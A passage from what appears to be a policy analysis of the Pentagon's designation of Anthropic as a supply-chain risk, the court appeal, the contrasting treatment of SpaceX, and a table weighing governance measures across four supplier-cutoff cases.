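Hegseth's decision does well on the first three tests because he signed it, cited a statute and notified the company the next day. Review was available but slow. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, weighing the military's needs in wartime against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The deadline for removing Claude fell on 2 September, 23 days before the court ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic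 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

The Pentagon has treated SpaceX much more leniently than Anthropic. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk five days after it refused a contract term. More than seven weeks after Ukrainian drones began losing their links, he had announced no such step against SpaceX and had publicly pointed to its terms of service as an explanation. On the majority's reading, which ignores motive, a supplier that slows a service the Pentagon has bought looks at least as much like a supply-chain risk as one that openly declines certain uses.

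The government may have had innocent reasons not to discipline SpaceX. If the order came from inside the White House, as Reuters reported, SpaceX did what the government wanted. The 2018 law protects the government's own systems, and a service for Ukraine may fall outside it. The Pentagon can also replace Claude with another company's model, but it has no replacement for SpaceX, which launches more than 80 per cent of the mass that reaches orbit. This last explanation is the most worrying, because it would mean the government can discipline only the suppliers it does not need very much.

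### Measures and cases

The table shows what each measure would probably have changed about each of four decisions if it had been in force at the time.

| Measure | Kherson, 2022 | Starshield limits, 2026 | WhatsApp's chatbot ban | Starlink in Uganda, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms on notice and changes | A breach to complain of, and perhaps a warning to the troops | Notice, if Washington enforced it | Little, since Meta wrote the terms | Nothing |
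| Government control of satellites | Washington decides instead of Musk | Stops Musk acting alone, but not a White House order | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second suppliers | Little, as no rival was ready | Keeps some fixed sites online, but few fast drones | Already available to users with other apps | Little, as rivals would face the same order |
| Duty to serve | Only if it covered armies abroad | Only if it covered armies abroad | Prevents the ban | Little, as lawful orders are an exception |
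| Competition orders | Nothing | Nothing | Restored or kept access in the EU and Brazil | Nothing |
| Signed public orders | Shows whether any official was involved | Shows who decided | Nothing | Names the official, but service still stops |
| Protected logs and inspection | Establishes the facts in days instead of years | Separates a fault from a decision | Little, as Meta announced the ban | Little |
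| Human-rights due diligence | Might have prompted a warning | Might have exempted interceptors | Little | Might have led SpaceX to contest or narrow the order |
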